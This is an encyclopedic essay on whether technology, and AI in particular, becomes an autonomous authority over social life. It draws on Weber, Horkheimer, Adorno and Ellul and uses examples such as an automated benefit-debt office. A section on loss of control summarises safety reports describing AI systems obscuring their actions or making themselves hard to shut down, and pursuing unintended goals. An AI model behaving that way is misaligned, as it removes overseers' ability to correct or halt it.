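# AI as an autonomous authority over social life, and the argument that technology becomes an end in itself

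## The question and the terms it needs

In social theory and the philosophy of technology, the idea of autonomous technology is that people build modern technology to serve their own purposes, but it comes to develop by a logic that nobody directs and in time supplies the purposes as well. The German sociologist Max Weber provided a basis for this idea with his account of how calculation and bureaucracy spread through modern life. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul, the philosophers of the Frankfurt School and the American political theorist Langdon Winner each developed a version, and they disagreed about how the process works and whether anyone can stop it. Artificial intelligence has given the argument new examples, because software now makes decisions about people that officials, managers and editors used to make, and some AI systems carry out long tasks with little supervision.

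An office that pays benefits to people on low incomes might use software to compare the income a claimant declared with her tax records. The software then calculates an overpayment and sends her a letter demanding the money back, without any official having looked at her file.

Who decided that she owes the money? The minister approved a plan to recover overpayments but has never heard of her. The programmer wrote a formula. The clerk did not write the letter sent in the department's name. The natural answer, "the computer decided," combines several claims that need separate evidence.

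### Three situations that go by the name "autonomous"

"Autonomous" sometimes describes a course of technical development that nobody steers, such as the one produced by competition between AI developers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a company that delays a model for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival, and governments may face a similar trade-off when they think other countries are pressing ahead. No participant controls the overall pace, though each makes choices that affect it. The resulting products may still be perfectly obedient, and a customer who dislikes one may be able to complain or stop paying. The American philosopher John Dewey described this condition in 1926, in a passage that Seth Lazar (2024) uses as the epigraph to his chapter *Automatic Authorities*: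 the instrument becomes a master "not because it has a will but because man has not".

The benefit office is autonomous in a different way. Its formula may be ten lines of arithmetic with no goal, and the department that bought it could scrap it next month, so somebody does steer the technology. But if the letter gives no reasons, people cannot get the record changed by telephone, and deductions start before any appeal, then those who receive the institution's automated decisions cannot effectively challenge them.

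A machine can pursue goals by itself without having power over anyone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It was following an objective that nobody had meant to give it. But it had no power over anyone, because the researchers could end the run and nobody's income depended on where the agent went.

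These situations can combine. Companies in a race could sell goal-pursuing agents to an office that hears no appeals. But each inference from one situation to another needs its own argument. The conclusion that machines will soon pursue ends of their own doesn't follow from the race between companies without a further premise about machines.

### Power, obedience and the right to be obeyed

The debt letter works because people act on it. Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, defined power as the probability that someone in a social relationship can carry out his own will despite resistance, whatever that probability rests on. He defined domination (*Herrschaft*) more narrowly, as the probability that a given group of people will obey a command with a specific content. A bank with a monopoly has power over its customers because it can dictate terms to them, but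 Weber did not count that alone as authority. Authority requires people to act on a command because it is a command, whatever they think of its merits. Weber used the term discipline for obedience that habit has made prompt and automatic.

The claimant and the clerk in the benefit office fall into different categories. The claimant may pay because she cannot afford to hold out, and Weber recognized that people often submit out of helplessness. The clerk, who enters the debt because the screen shows it, as he has entered many others, comes closer to discipline.

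Weber thought that habit and self-interest were too weak to sustain a system of rule, so rulers also cultivate a belief in their legitimacy. That belief may rest on tradition, on devotion to an exceptional person, or on the legality of rules and the right of office-holders to issue commands under them. Under legal authority, people owe obedience to an impersonal order, and to an official only within the scope of his office. If the rule and the office bind a claimant, rather than the individual official, then a letter written by software can bind her just as well, provided it carries the department's name.

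For Weber, though, "legitimate" described what people believe. Political philosophers mostly use the word for an actual right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004, revised 2025), a state has de facto authority when it keeps order and people generally obey it because many of them, or enough of its officials, think it has the right to rule. Whether it does have that right is a separate question. Weber's legitimate authority is therefore what philosophers call de facto authority. The debt software could have full de facto authority, with every clerk and claimant complying, without having legitimate authority in the philosophers' sense.

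In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer starts from the kind of reason a command is supposed to give. A friend's advice is one more reason to weigh with the rest, but an authority's directive is both a reason to act and a reason not to act on certain competing reasons. For example, a manager's instruction can exclude an employee's view that another method would be quicker without excluding his objection that the job is dangerous.

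Raz then offered a test, the normal justification thesis. Under this test, authority is normally justified when a person is likely to comply better with the reasons that already apply to her by accepting the authority's directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly. Raz did not think passing the test was always sufficient. The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff had rejected the idea that authority can be justified, because he held that a rational person must always act on her own moral assessment and never defer to someone else's.

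Raz's test supports deferring to machines more readily than it may seem to. If software computes overpayments more accurately than clerks do, a clerk who defers to it will apply the law correctly more often than one who redoes the sums. But the software may track only some of the relevant reasons. A program that gets the arithmetic right may have no data on whether a particular family has a lawful ground for keeping the money, and in that case the test supports deferring to it only on the arithmetic.

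The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates theoretical authority, which gives reasons to believe something, from practical authority, which gives reasons to act. A doctor's diagnosis has theoretical authority, and a risk score has at most that. But an office that acts on every score without a further decision gives the scores practical authority, and it can drift into doing so without anyone having proposed it.

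Lazar's term "Automatic Authorities" covers automated computing systems used to exercise power over people by largely determining what they may know, what they may have and what their options will be. A system that sets bail recommendations gives somebody power *over* defendants, whereas a drawing program gives its user power *to* make pictures. Power over people varies in degree (how much it can do to a person), scope (how much of the person's life it reaches) and concentration (how many people are subject to the same power-holder). Lazar expects automation to increase all three, since a single change to a feed-ranking algorithm can reach billions of people.

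Lazar treats software as a tool if it runs fixed rules, or if its designers or users effectively control it. In those cases, the people behind it hold the power. If the software's behaviour comes from its own learning, and its speed and scale put it beyond their effective control, he thinks the system itself may hold power. He considers chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude fairly clear cases of this. That fits poorly with his test, because he also says that companies govern their users by deciding what the models will refuse to do. A company that can retrain or withdraw a model keeps a good deal of control over it, even when the company cannot predict a particular answer.

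He also uses the word "power" only for something agents exercise, although social structures shape what happens to people too. In this usage, a race between companies that nobody steers has no power over anyone, however tightly it constrains them, and saying that technology "rules" society through such a race is a figure of speech.

Good results do not settle whether an exercise of power is legitimate. Lazar asks what the power is for, how it operates and who wields it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Google and Apple chose a decentralised protocol for exposure notification on smartphones. It protected privacy but could not supplement health authorities' manual contact tracing. Lazar objects that in a democracy the decision belonged to the public health authorities, even if the companies struck the right balance.

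### Neutral tool or way of life

Critics of technology worry about power over people, but they also argue about what tools are. In *Critical Theory of Technology*, the philosopher Andrew Feenberg sorts the established positions into instrumental and substantive theories.

On the instrumental view technology is neutral, and Feenberg unpacks "neutral" into four claims:

- A tool is indifferent to the ends that people use it for.
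- It is indifferent to the political system around it: a steam turbine works under capitalism and under socialism.
- It rests on true statements about cause and effect, which hold in every society.
- The same standard of efficiency measures it everywhere.

If all this is right, values serve only as limits on technology. A society may refuse a technology on moral or religious grounds, but it loses efficiency by doing so.

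Substantive theory, which Feenberg associates with Ellul and the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, denies that technology is neutral. It holds that what the use of technology does to people and nature matters more than the goals it nominally serves. Technology becomes an environment and a way of life, with values that override older ones. Feenberg's example is fast food, which replaces the family dinner. A defender of the neutral view will answer that the meal is nourishing and saves trouble. Feenberg objects that the defender has already judged dinner by how efficiently it provides calories and has ignored the ritual. The example illustrates a hidden standard well, but it is thin evidence about causes, and Feenberg concedes that nobody claims fast food caused the decline of the traditional family. He criticizes both camps for treating technology as something to take or leave, without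 asking whether people could design it differently.

Technological determinism is the thesis that technology is the main cause of social change. People often confuse it with the separate claim that technology cannot be steered. A historian can hold that railways remade every town they reached and also that parliaments chose the routes. A gadget might also develop without anyone directing it and change very little.

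### An end in itself

The substantive theorists' complaint is often summarized as "technology has become an end in itself." This phrase has at least three meanings.

The claim that technology becomes an end in itself may mean that people's values have changed. They once wanted efficiency for the sake of something else, perhaps a shorter working day, and now they value it without asking what it is for. The diner in Feenberg's example, who thinks of supper as fuel, has partly made this change.

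An organisation can also keep a tool after its purpose has gone, without anyone coming to value it for its own sake. Suppose the benefit office bought its matching software to catch a type of fraud that a later change in the law made impossible. The office might still keep the software because the contract has three years to run, the staff know the system, and the number of letters sent is reported as a measure of performance.

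In the strongest sense, technology is an "end in itself" when a system reproduces itself regardless of what anyone values. For example, each firm adopts a technology because its rivals have, which pressures the next firm to do the same. All of them might regret the result and still continue.

Interviews and opinion surveys could show that people have come to value the means for its own sake. Contracts and budgets would show that a tool has outlived its purpose. Evidence for the self-reproducing system would have to show that people keep adopting the technology against their own stated preferences. The remedies differ as well. An audit might get the useless fraud software removed, but one firm dropping out does not end a race.

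### Losing control, passively and actively

AI safety research has its own terms for the fear that humans will cease to be in charge. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt its behaviour if it acts in unwanted ways. It defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". In the 2026 edition, the last condition is instead that regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible.

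In the 2025 wording, loss of control is *passive* when people delegate important decisions to systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, or when they stop checking because they trust the system and nobody requires them to check. It is *active* when the system behaves in ways that undermine human control, for instance by obscuring what it is doing or making itself hard to shut down. Someone may have designed or instructed it to do so, or the behaviour may be unintended. Passive loss of control does not require a machine that acts against oversight, so it can happen even with a simple formula. The 2026 edition mentions the passive kind only in a footnote and describes it on a larger scale, as an effect of broad adoption and over-reliance on AI for decisions and other important functions of society. An office where nobody reads the files fits the 2025 wording well,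 but would be at most a small part of what the 2026 wording describes.

The passive variety of loss of control fits awkwardly with the general definition. A department whose officials haven't checked a letter from its debt software in years has stopped exercising control, but it hasn't lost control in the strict sense if it could still turn the software off. It loses control when it can no longer take it back, and how anyone would notice that moment is a hard empirical question.

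Definitions of "loss of control" vary, as the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 acknowledged. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both humans passively ceding control and AI systems actively undermining it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) sets the threshold where developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour, but examines only unintended active cases. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as reproduced in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. These definitions differ on who must lose control and which abilities they must lose. For example, a developer might be unable to predict its model while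 a government can still close the data centre. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that enough disruption would cause humans to lose control even if no AI gained it, a possibility that the word "takeover" obscures.

### Four questions for a practical case

"Who decided?" is easier to answer when split into separate questions about who sets the system's objective, who obeys its output, who can contest that output, and who can switch the system off.

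Usually more than one person sets the objective. The minister wanted to recover money that people had received in error, and an engineer had to turn that wish into something a program could compute. Lazar observes that engineers of recommender systems likewise choose a measurable target, which may be a poor stand-in for what matters. The question of who obeys covers the clerk as well as the claimant. It also shows where de facto authority lies, because the software has little of it if officials regularly set its output aside. To contest a decision, a person has to learn that it exists, find out the grounds, and reach someone with the power to change it, and a formal right of appeal may provide none of these.

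Switching off can leave an office unable to assess claims, though it looks like the simplest of the four because somebody always has access to the server. If the office has dismissed the caseworkers who knew how to assess a claim by hand, the director can still stop the program, but the next morning nobody can work out what anyone should receive.

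## How means come to count as ends in Weber, Horkheimer and Adorno

Long before software existed, Weber described bureaucracy as an institution that people could not safely shut down. He argued that officials who hold the files and the training are very hard to replace at short notice, and that chaos follows if they stop work. He thought this dependence grew out of the same qualities that made bureaucracy attractive.

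A bureaucracy in Weber's sense has fixed areas of responsibility, a hierarchy of offices, written records, and trained, salaried officials who apply general rules regardless of whom they are dealing with. A merchant who knows the rules can work out his customs charges in advance, and he pays the same as a rival whom the official likes. Weber compared bureaucracy's advantage over older kinds of administration to that of machines over hand production. He also noticed that almost anyone who gains control of a bureaucracy can use it, so an occupying army need only replace the people at the top.

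### Calculable procedure and the values it serves

Weber distinguished how well a procedure runs from how good its purpose is. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* he defined the *formal rationality* of economic action as the extent to which people can and do calculate it in numbers. Money accounting is the clearest case. *Substantive rationality* is the extent to which economic action provides for a given group of people in line with some ultimate value. That value might be equality, strength in war or a feudal ideal of rank, so an arrangement can be substantively rational by one standard and irrational by another. The two kinds of rationality can conflict. Weber thought capital accounting could be most precise only where owners controlled their workers, and he considered that subjection substantively irrational.

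The benefit office's formula is highly rational in the formal sense, even if it drives families into hardship. A caseworker who quietly waives a debt may serve a substantive value, but she makes the office's decisions less calculable.

Weber called the long historical trend towards calculable procedure "rationalisation". *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector* (Mökander and Schroeder, 2024) illustrates it with taxation. Medieval rulers used custom or rule of thumb to set collective quotas for towns and villages, and left local nobles to collect them. Modern states apply explicit rules to whole populations. This requires a bureaucracy, and the tax revenue then pays to expand it.

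### The iron cage

*The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism*, which Weber first published in 1904 and 1905, comes closer to showing how a means becomes an end. The Puritans it describes worked methodically and lived frugally because they were looking for signs that God had saved them. Their habits helped to build an economy of bookkeeping and machine production. Once that economy existed, it no longer depended on their faith, because anyone born into it had to work by its rules to make a living. The Puritan preacher Richard Baxter had wanted believers to wear their concern for possessions like a light cloak they could throw off at any moment. In the standard English translation, Weber writes that the cloak has become an "iron cage".

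The phrase "iron cage" comes from the American sociologist Talcott Parsons's 1930 translation. Weber wrote *stahlhartes Gehäuse*, which the sociologist Peter Baehr translates as "shell as hard as steel" in a 2001 article on the metaphor. Baehr argues that the difference matters because a cage only confines a creature, whereas a shell is part of the animal's body. The German phrase suggests that the economic order has formed the people inside it.

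The later part of Weber's story doesn't depend on how much Puritanism contributed to capitalism, which historians have long disputed. However capitalism began, people who have to earn wages under it will go on working methodically whether or not they value methodical work. Weber's gloom about this result is a separate judgment, and Mökander and Schroeder don't share it. They point out that a state bureaucracy that works well can also leave people freer to pursue their private lives.

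### Horkheimer's four steps

Weber held that reasoning could not settle which ultimate values people should serve. Max Horkheimer, who directed the Institute of Social Research in Frankfurt and then in exile after the Nazis closed it, thought this concession was part of the problem. In a footnote to *Eclipse of Reason*, Horkheimer (1947) complained that even Weber's "substantial" rationality offered no basis for distinguishing one end from another, and so was just another way of coordinating means. His own argument has four steps.

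1. **People shrink reason to the fitting of means to ends.** Asked what is reasonable, the average person will name things that are obviously useful. Horkheimer calls this *subjective reason*, the ability to calculate probabilities and so match the right means to a given end. Plato, Aristotle and the German idealists had a wider conception, *objective reason*, in which a person's aims could themselves be reasonable or unreasonable according to their place in the order of the world. In the essay *End of Reason*, Horkheimer remarks that reason in the narrow sense is as indispensable in modern war as it has always been in business.
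2. **Reason can then no longer criticise ends.** On the narrow conception, people can rationally compare two aims only if both serve a third, and then both are means. To say that justice is better than injustice comes to sound like saying that red is more beautiful than blue. Horkheimer draws a political consequence. If a powerful economic group found it useful to set up a dictatorship, nobody could object on grounds of reason, except by warning the group that its own interests might suffer.
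3. **Measurable standards fill the gap.** People still have to judge actions by something. They can assess efficiency, control and survival without first deciding what is good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Max Horkheimer*, the drive for self-preservation spreads until it is the only end left, and by then people have lost any real idea of why the life they are preserving matters.
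4. **Control becomes its own purpose.** People once wanted mastery over nature for the sake of happiness, health or wealth. Now these goals count only for what they contribute to the functioning of the system, as when a firm looks after its employees' health in order to cut sick leave. Horkheimer wrote that "domination becomes 'internalized' for domination's sake". Rollins College's *Max Horkheimer, "The Revolt of Nature"*, a page of teaching notes, quotes his description of an exploitation of nature with "no aim set by reason, and therefore no limit".

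Horkheimer explains the first step historically. Thinkers used reason to discredit superstition by showing that people had projected their own fears and wishes onto the world. But in attacking myths they relied on concepts such as truth and justice, and others later turned the same method against those concepts. Horkheimer thought this discredited the idea of a reasonable aim, just as it had discredited belief in demons, though nobody had intended that result.

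### What *Dialectic of Enlightenment* adds

Horkheimer wrote *Dialectic of Enlightenment* with the philosopher Theodor Adorno. They circulated it as a typescript in 1944 and published it in 1947. They use "enlightenment" to mean the advance of thought in general, starting well before Homer. Their opening chapter, *The Concept of Enlightenment*, treats the English philosopher Francis Bacon as enlightenment's spokesman. Bacon hoped that systematic enquiry would make human beings the masters of nature. Horkheimer and Adorno reply that this mastery is now exercised over human beings themselves.

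Part of Horkheimer and Adorno's case is that using nature on a large scale requires mastery over other people, because it depends on their labour. They read an episode of the *Odyssey* as a picture of this. Odysseus has to sail past the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax and orders them to row, and he has himself tied to the mast so that he can listen. Everyone survives, but the rowers never learn what the song is like, and Odysseus, whom Horkheimer and Adorno compare to a concert audience, can do nothing about what he hears.

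The ropes also stand for mastery over oneself. To carry out a long plan, people have to suppress the impulses that would interrupt it. Later in the book, in *Odysseus or Myth and Enlightenment*, Horkheimer and Adorno claim that this self-control "practically always" destroys the self it was supposed to serve, because the suppressed desires belong to the living being it was meant to preserve. They call the outcome "the enthronement of the means as the end". Elsewhere they find an extreme case in the novels of the Marquis de Sade, whose characters, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, organise their orgies so rigorously that the organisation takes precedence over the pleasure.

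In the opening chapter, *The Concept of Enlightenment*, Horkheimer and Adorno complain that philosophers had come to equate thought with mathematics. They say thought had become an automatic process modelled on the machine, so that a machine could finally replace it. This now reads like a forecast of machines that think, but they meant it as a criticism of philosophy.

This evidence is uneven. An epic poem can show that its audience knew the conflict between self-control and happiness, but not that self-control produces the domination of labourers or that the pattern holds across three thousand years. "Practically always" is also too strong. A woman who gives up drinking so that she can see her grandchildren grow up may well live to see it, and enjoy it.

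### The premise that makes the argument work

Horkheimer's third step doesn't follow from his second without a further premise. A gardener may be convinced that no argument could ever prove gardening worthwhile, but she still buys a spade for the sake of the garden and leaves it in the shed all winter. The garden is still her end even if nobody can justify it, and she has no reason to start treating the spade as an end instead.

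The second step is also overstated. Someone who thinks ultimate values are a matter of choice can still criticise a person's aim for resting on a false belief or conflicting with other things that person wants. Weber thought scholarship could do this, and said so in "Science as a Vocation", the lecture Horkheimer cites as an example of Weber's pessimism.

Control and survival might crowd out other aims because they help with nearly all of them. (AI safety researchers make a similar argument about artificial agents, called instrumental convergence.) But being useful for every purpose doesn't make something the final purpose. Most people who want money, for example, want it in order to spend it. For the means to become ends, something has to keep people from ever getting past securing them.

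Horkheimer and Adorno think means come to count as ends because of the capitalist economy and the power of those who control production in it. They write in *The Concept of Enlightenment* that the division of labour forces individuals to mould themselves to the technical apparatus "body and soul", and that reason has become merely an aid to the economic apparatus. According to a passage of *Eclipse of Reason* in the online collection For Work / Against Work, a person can preserve himself only by adjusting to what the system requires for its own preservation. A manufacturer who stops cutting costs risks bankruptcy, and a worker who can't keep up the pace loses her wage. Both may have other aims, but each day they have to serve the apparatus first.

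This premise makes the third step plausible. But the premise now provides most of the support for that step, so it is unclear what the decline of reason still contributes. Even monks who believe firmly in an objective good have to watch their costs if their brewery competes with commercial ones. Perhaps the narrowing of reason makes breweries harder to regulate, because legislators no longer feel able to call a practice unjust and can only call it inefficient. This claim about how politics works could be investigated, but Horkheimer and Adorno offer little evidence for it.

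Horkheimer and Adorno are also inconsistent about the premise. In *Odysseus or Myth and Enlightenment* they say in a single sentence that the confusion of means with ends is turning into open madness under late capitalism and that it is already detectable in the earliest history of the self. A different economy might correct the confusion if capitalism is to blame, but a change of ownership would achieve very little if the cause is self-control as such. Horkheimer had held the first view in the 1930s, when, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he traced suffering to the irrational organisation of society and looked to a planned socialist economy for the remedy.

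Delanty and Harris (2021), in *Critical theory and the question of technology*, emphasise the social side of the argument by contrasting the Frankfurt School with conservative critics, who connected technology less closely with capitalism. They find no nostalgia in the Frankfurt texts for a time before technology. The passage from Horkheimer's *Critique of Instrumental Reason* (2012), a reissued collection of later essays, also points to social conditions, including the centralisation of economic power and a technology that is becoming fully automated. This social version of the argument is easier to defend because it identifies a pressure that someone could look for. It is also less sweeping, because the pressure should be weaker wherever people can make a living without serving the apparatus.

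### Habermas's objection

Jürgen Habermas, the best-known member of the Frankfurt School's second generation, thought that *Dialectic of Enlightenment* undermined itself. If reasoning is only an instrument of self-preservation and domination, then so is the book's own reasoning, and readers have no grounds for accepting its conclusions. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of this line of criticism, the book attacks reason so completely that it leaves no rational basis for criticising society.

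Some of Adorno's defenders welcome the charge of contradiction. *It only needs all*, an openDemocracy essay on rereading *Dialectic of Enlightenment* seventy years after its publication, argues that the contradiction was the point, as the word "dialectic" in the book's title indicates. This defence is weak because announcing a contradiction doesn't remove it.

A better reply is that the attack on reason was only partial. The Institute for Social Ecology's *Redeeming Reason* (1998) disputes the common reading of the book as a wholesale rejection of rationality, and quotes Adorno in support. In the quoted passage, he objects to a *lack* of rationality, because people had perfected the calculable means of domination at the expense of the goal, "a rational human order". He wanted to treat that kind of rationality as a part that had broken away from a larger whole. In *Reason Against Itself*,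 Horkheimer similarly asks reason to reconstruct its own history and understand its self-destructive tendencies, which would be pointless if no reasoning could be trusted.

The reply answers the charge of self-refutation, but Adorno's defenders must still say what kind of reasoning can be trusted. Adorno proposed *nonidentity* thinking, which attends to whatever in a thing is not captured by the concept people apply to it. An official thinking in this way would notice what the label "overpaid claimant" leaves out about the woman it describes. Shea (2021), in *Postmetaphysical Conundrums*, argues that Horkheimer too bases his indictment of instrumental reason on this kind of thinking, hoping to avoid a return to a metaphysical order of values. Nonidentity thinking is a good way to find fault with a classification, but it gives much less guidance on what the office should do instead, and Horkheimer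 explicitly refused to offer a programme of action. Habermas looked for a firmer standard in the reasons that people give one another in discussion.

Even if his objection is correct, it does not refute the economic argument. Someone can observe that firms go bankrupt if they fail to cut costs, and worry about where that leads, without judging reason as a whole.

Heidegger avoids the objection in a different way, because he doesn't accuse anyone of reasoning badly. In his 1954 essay "The Question Concerning Technology", he used *Gestell*, usually translated as "enframing", for the way things appear to modern people as stock to be ordered and used. Once a hydroelectric plant stands in the Rhine, the river appears as a supplier of water pressure, and to the holiday industry it appears as scenery to be supplied on demand. Someone may think hard about her ends while everything, including the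 people who work for her, already looks to her like a resource. A better argument can't correct this, because things appear this way before any arguing starts. According to Delanty and Harris, the practical difference is that Heidegger looked back to an earlier stage at which technology still served goals, whereas the critical theorists wanted to reassert goals in the present. Heidegger's account is also harder to test, since it is unclear what observation would count against it.

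### A tax system that works as intended

Mökander and Schroeder's hypothetical case is useful because nothing in it malfunctions. A country reaches a broad consensus on reducing economic inequality, and its politicians stop arguing about tax rates and hand the problem to an AI system. Mökander and Schroeder admit that such a consensus is unlikely, and they don't recommend the scheme.

The system uses reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a score and gradually favours the actions that score well. The designers must first write a goal function that expresses "less inequality" as a number. They must also choose what the system can change, such as rates or exemptions, and which data it can use, including records of income and wealth and information about how citizens think and behave. The system then varies the tax rules for different groups, measures how people respond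 and adjusts the rules again. It repeats this indefinitely on the same population it is taxing.

The goal function already raises difficulties. The Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality, is 0 when everyone has the same income and approaches 1 when one person has everything. In a country of two people with incomes of 20 and 60, it is 0.25. If both have 15, it is 0, so a system that minimises the coefficient alone would rank this outcome higher, even though both people are poorer. Mökander and Schroeder therefore say that the goal would need a constraint, perhaps the philosopher John Rawls's principle of doing the best for the worst off. That principle would rule out reducing the poorer person's income from 20 to 15.

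With the constraint in place, suppose the system finds that abolishing the tax deduction for charitable gifts reduces inequality. A woman who gives a tenth of her income to her church complains. Nobody has made a mistake, but the system gives no weight to anything outside its goal function and constraints, and its designers left out the value she is defending. They could add it, since Mökander and Schroeder expect any realistic goal to combine several measures. But someone would then have to put a number on how much religious giving is worth relative to equality, and she may object to that as well.

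Mökander and Schroeder add that citizens see taxes as their contribution to society or to one another. The system treats their willingness to pay as another response to measure and influence. They argue that this overrides people's sense of their obligations to each other and undermines their idea of themselves as people who make their own decisions. Audits and transparency rules wouldn't remove the problem, because the critics are worried about the system pursuing its goal consistently and efficiently, and an audit could confirm that it was doing so.

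Mökander and Schroeder note that the United States already uses its tax code to reward and steer many kinds of behaviour. Experiments that never stopped and covered everyone would be a large change, but one of degree. Mökander and Schroeder also agree with the philosophers Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that automation can protect people from the whims of individual officials. The technology exists only in part. Other researchers have used reinforcement learning to design tax policies in simulation, but according to Mökander and Schroeder, even Sweden lacks the complete financial data that a real system would need.

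The example bears on Horkheimer's second step, but it doesn't reach his fourth because nobody in this country has come to value control for its own sake. Science is supposed to supply the means and leave the ends to the public, but Mökander and Schroeder point out that a system which shapes citizens' preferences is in practice shaping ends too. If support for the policy rises after ten years, the government can't tell whether people have judged the policy and approved of it or the system has found the treatment that produces approval.

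That also limits the main benefit that Mökander and Schroeder see in the scheme. A computer needs an explicit goal, so politicians would have to write down what they want, and everyone could read and debate it. That debate is only worth having if the citizens' views are still their own. Even if parliament forbade the system to use data on attitudes, a system that learns from behaviour alone might still change what people think about taxes, and nobody would be measuring the change.

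## Ellul's argument that technique grows and selects by itself

Horkheimer and Adorno blamed the capitalist economy for making people serve the apparatus of production before they could pursue anything else. Jacques Ellul, who taught the history of institutions at the University of Bordeaux, thought this pressure would persist no matter who owned the apparatus. In *The Technological Society* (published in French in 1954 and in English in 1964), he argued that efficient methods were spreading through every part of life, under communism as well as capitalism, and that people no longer really chose them. According to *Confronting the Technological Society*, a retrospective on the book in The New Atlantis, Marx remained the main influence on Ellul's sociology, but Ellul considered Marx's focus on capital out of date.

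### Technique, machines and older methods

Ellul's subject is *technique*, which he defined as "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency" in all areas of life. The word covers a lathe, but also a filing system, a sales script or a runner's training schedule. Ellul meant absolute efficiency at a given stage of development, so a better method may come later.

An activity becomes technique in this sense when somebody writes down how it is done, times it, compares it with the alternatives and looks for the best available means. A potter who works as her father taught her has a method, but that isn't enough to make her work technique.

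Machines are the model for technique, but only a part of it. Early industrial machines fitted badly into society, and much of what Ellul calls technique consisted of adapting society to them. For example, builders put up housing around the factories, and planners later laid out roads for the traffic of crowded cities.

Ellul thought that earlier societies had techniques but kept them within limits. People applied them in a few areas, such as farming and war, and left most of social life to custom. Their tools were simple, so results depended on the worker's skill. Methods belonged to a local culture and spread slowly beyond it. People could also refuse them, and Ellul claimed that many preferred consuming less to working harder.

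This picture makes the past look freer than it was. In the fourteenth century the abbot of St Albans confiscated his tenants' hand mills, so that they had to pay to grind their corn at his. The tenants had no more choice about the mill than a modern clerk has about the office software. Ellul can fairly say that it was the abbot who took away their choice, and that nobody thought efficiency had settled the matter.

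### How technique spreads

Ellul argued that under modern conditions, once specialists have measured the competing methods and found one that is plainly the most efficient, everyone adopts it, and the engineer who believes he is choosing only records the result of a calculation. He called this the *automatism* of technical choice, and used the industrial engineers' phrase "the one best way" for the most efficient method. He compared it to arithmetic, where nobody has a personal preference about whether four is more than three. Similarly, he thought that once surgeons could perform an operation that used to be impossible, the operation was no longer a matter of choice.

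Ellul used automatism to explain which method wins, and *self-augmentation* to explain why there are always new methods to compare. He thought technique had come to progress almost without decisive human intervention, because thousands of technicians each make small improvements and other technicians combine them. He proposed as laws that technical progress within a civilisation is irreversible and that it proceeds geometrically rather than arithmetically.

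The second law looks plausible because the number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of techniques. Ten techniques can form 45 pairs, and twenty can form 190. But most pairs are useless, and somebody has to find the useful ones, so the number of possible pairs doesn't predict the rate of invention.

Solving one problem also tends to create others. In *The Technological System*, Ellul (1980) takes an example from Georges Seurat's work on technology transfer. Manufacturers build larger machines because one produces as much as two old ones and costs less than the pair. The larger machines create problems that engineers can often solve only by working at the limits of current knowledge.

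Ellul used the history of textiles to show how one technique makes another necessary. The flying shuttle of 1733 let weavers work faster, so they ran short of yarn. James Hargreaves then invented the spinning jenny, which led to more yarn than the weavers could use, and Edmund Cartwright designed a power loom to use up the surplus. The large workshops that followed needed capital, transport and a workforce living nearby. Ellul traced the chain as far as the commercial entertainment that city workers came to need.

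Ellul's *monism* is the claim that all these techniques share a common character, so nobody can keep the good uses and discard the bad ones. In his example, citizens want the police to catch criminals, but to be sure of catching every criminal the police would have to watch everybody. Ellul concluded that surveillance of the innocent is part of efficient policing and not an abuse of it. He was right that the two are hard to separate, but a legislature can choose to let some criminals escape rather than have the police watch everybody.

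*Universalism* means that technique spreads geographically and into new areas of life. Trade and war carry it abroad, where it disrupts the customs that might have held it back. According to The New Atlantis's account of Ellul's view, families and rural districts in nineteenth-century Europe had already lost some of their hold on people, leaving them free to move to the cities for work. When companies exported factory work, they reproduced the same instability elsewhere, so technique helped to create the conditions it needs.

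Ellul's most ambitious claim is that technique is autonomous. His first example is Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American engineer who timed factory workers' movements and treated the plant as a closed whole with its own purpose. Ellul extended the idea to society. He argued that industry and the military adopted automation because it had become technically possible, and that economic, political and moral considerations came afterwards. He wrote of morality: "Technique tolerates no judgment from without and accepts no limitation."

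Ellul's own history makes it hard to accept this independence in full. He attributed the rise of technique in the nineteenth century to five conditions, one of which was a clear intention, throughout society, to exploit technical possibilities. The textile example also depends on the economy. Weavers who were short of yarn would pay more for it, which gave inventors a reason to work on spinning. Without buyers and prices, the shortage might have lasted a long time.

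Ellul later wrote that no technology, "however autonomous it may be", can develop outside a given economic, political and intellectual context. Technique could still be autonomous if that context determines whether it grows, while technical considerations determine the direction. This weaker claim is still hard to reconcile with the subsidies, patents and military budgets that governments use to favour one direction over another.

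### A system without feedback

By the 1970s Ellul thought that separate techniques had joined up into a system. The factory Seurat described is an example. In older factories, families of machines stood in separate workshops with stocks of material between them, so a breakdown in one workshop did not stop the next. In newer factories, material flows continuously from one very large machine to another, with no stocks to absorb a failure. The operators need information from every stage at once, which they can't get without computers.

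Ellul argued that the technological system as a whole lacks feedback, the process by which information about results comes back and changes what produced them. A thermostat uses feedback when it switches off the heating because a room is too warm. When a technique does harm, however, people usually leave it in place and add another to deal with the consequences. For example, a city with congested roads installs computerised traffic signals and then noise barriers, without revisiting the planning decision that put homes so far from jobs.

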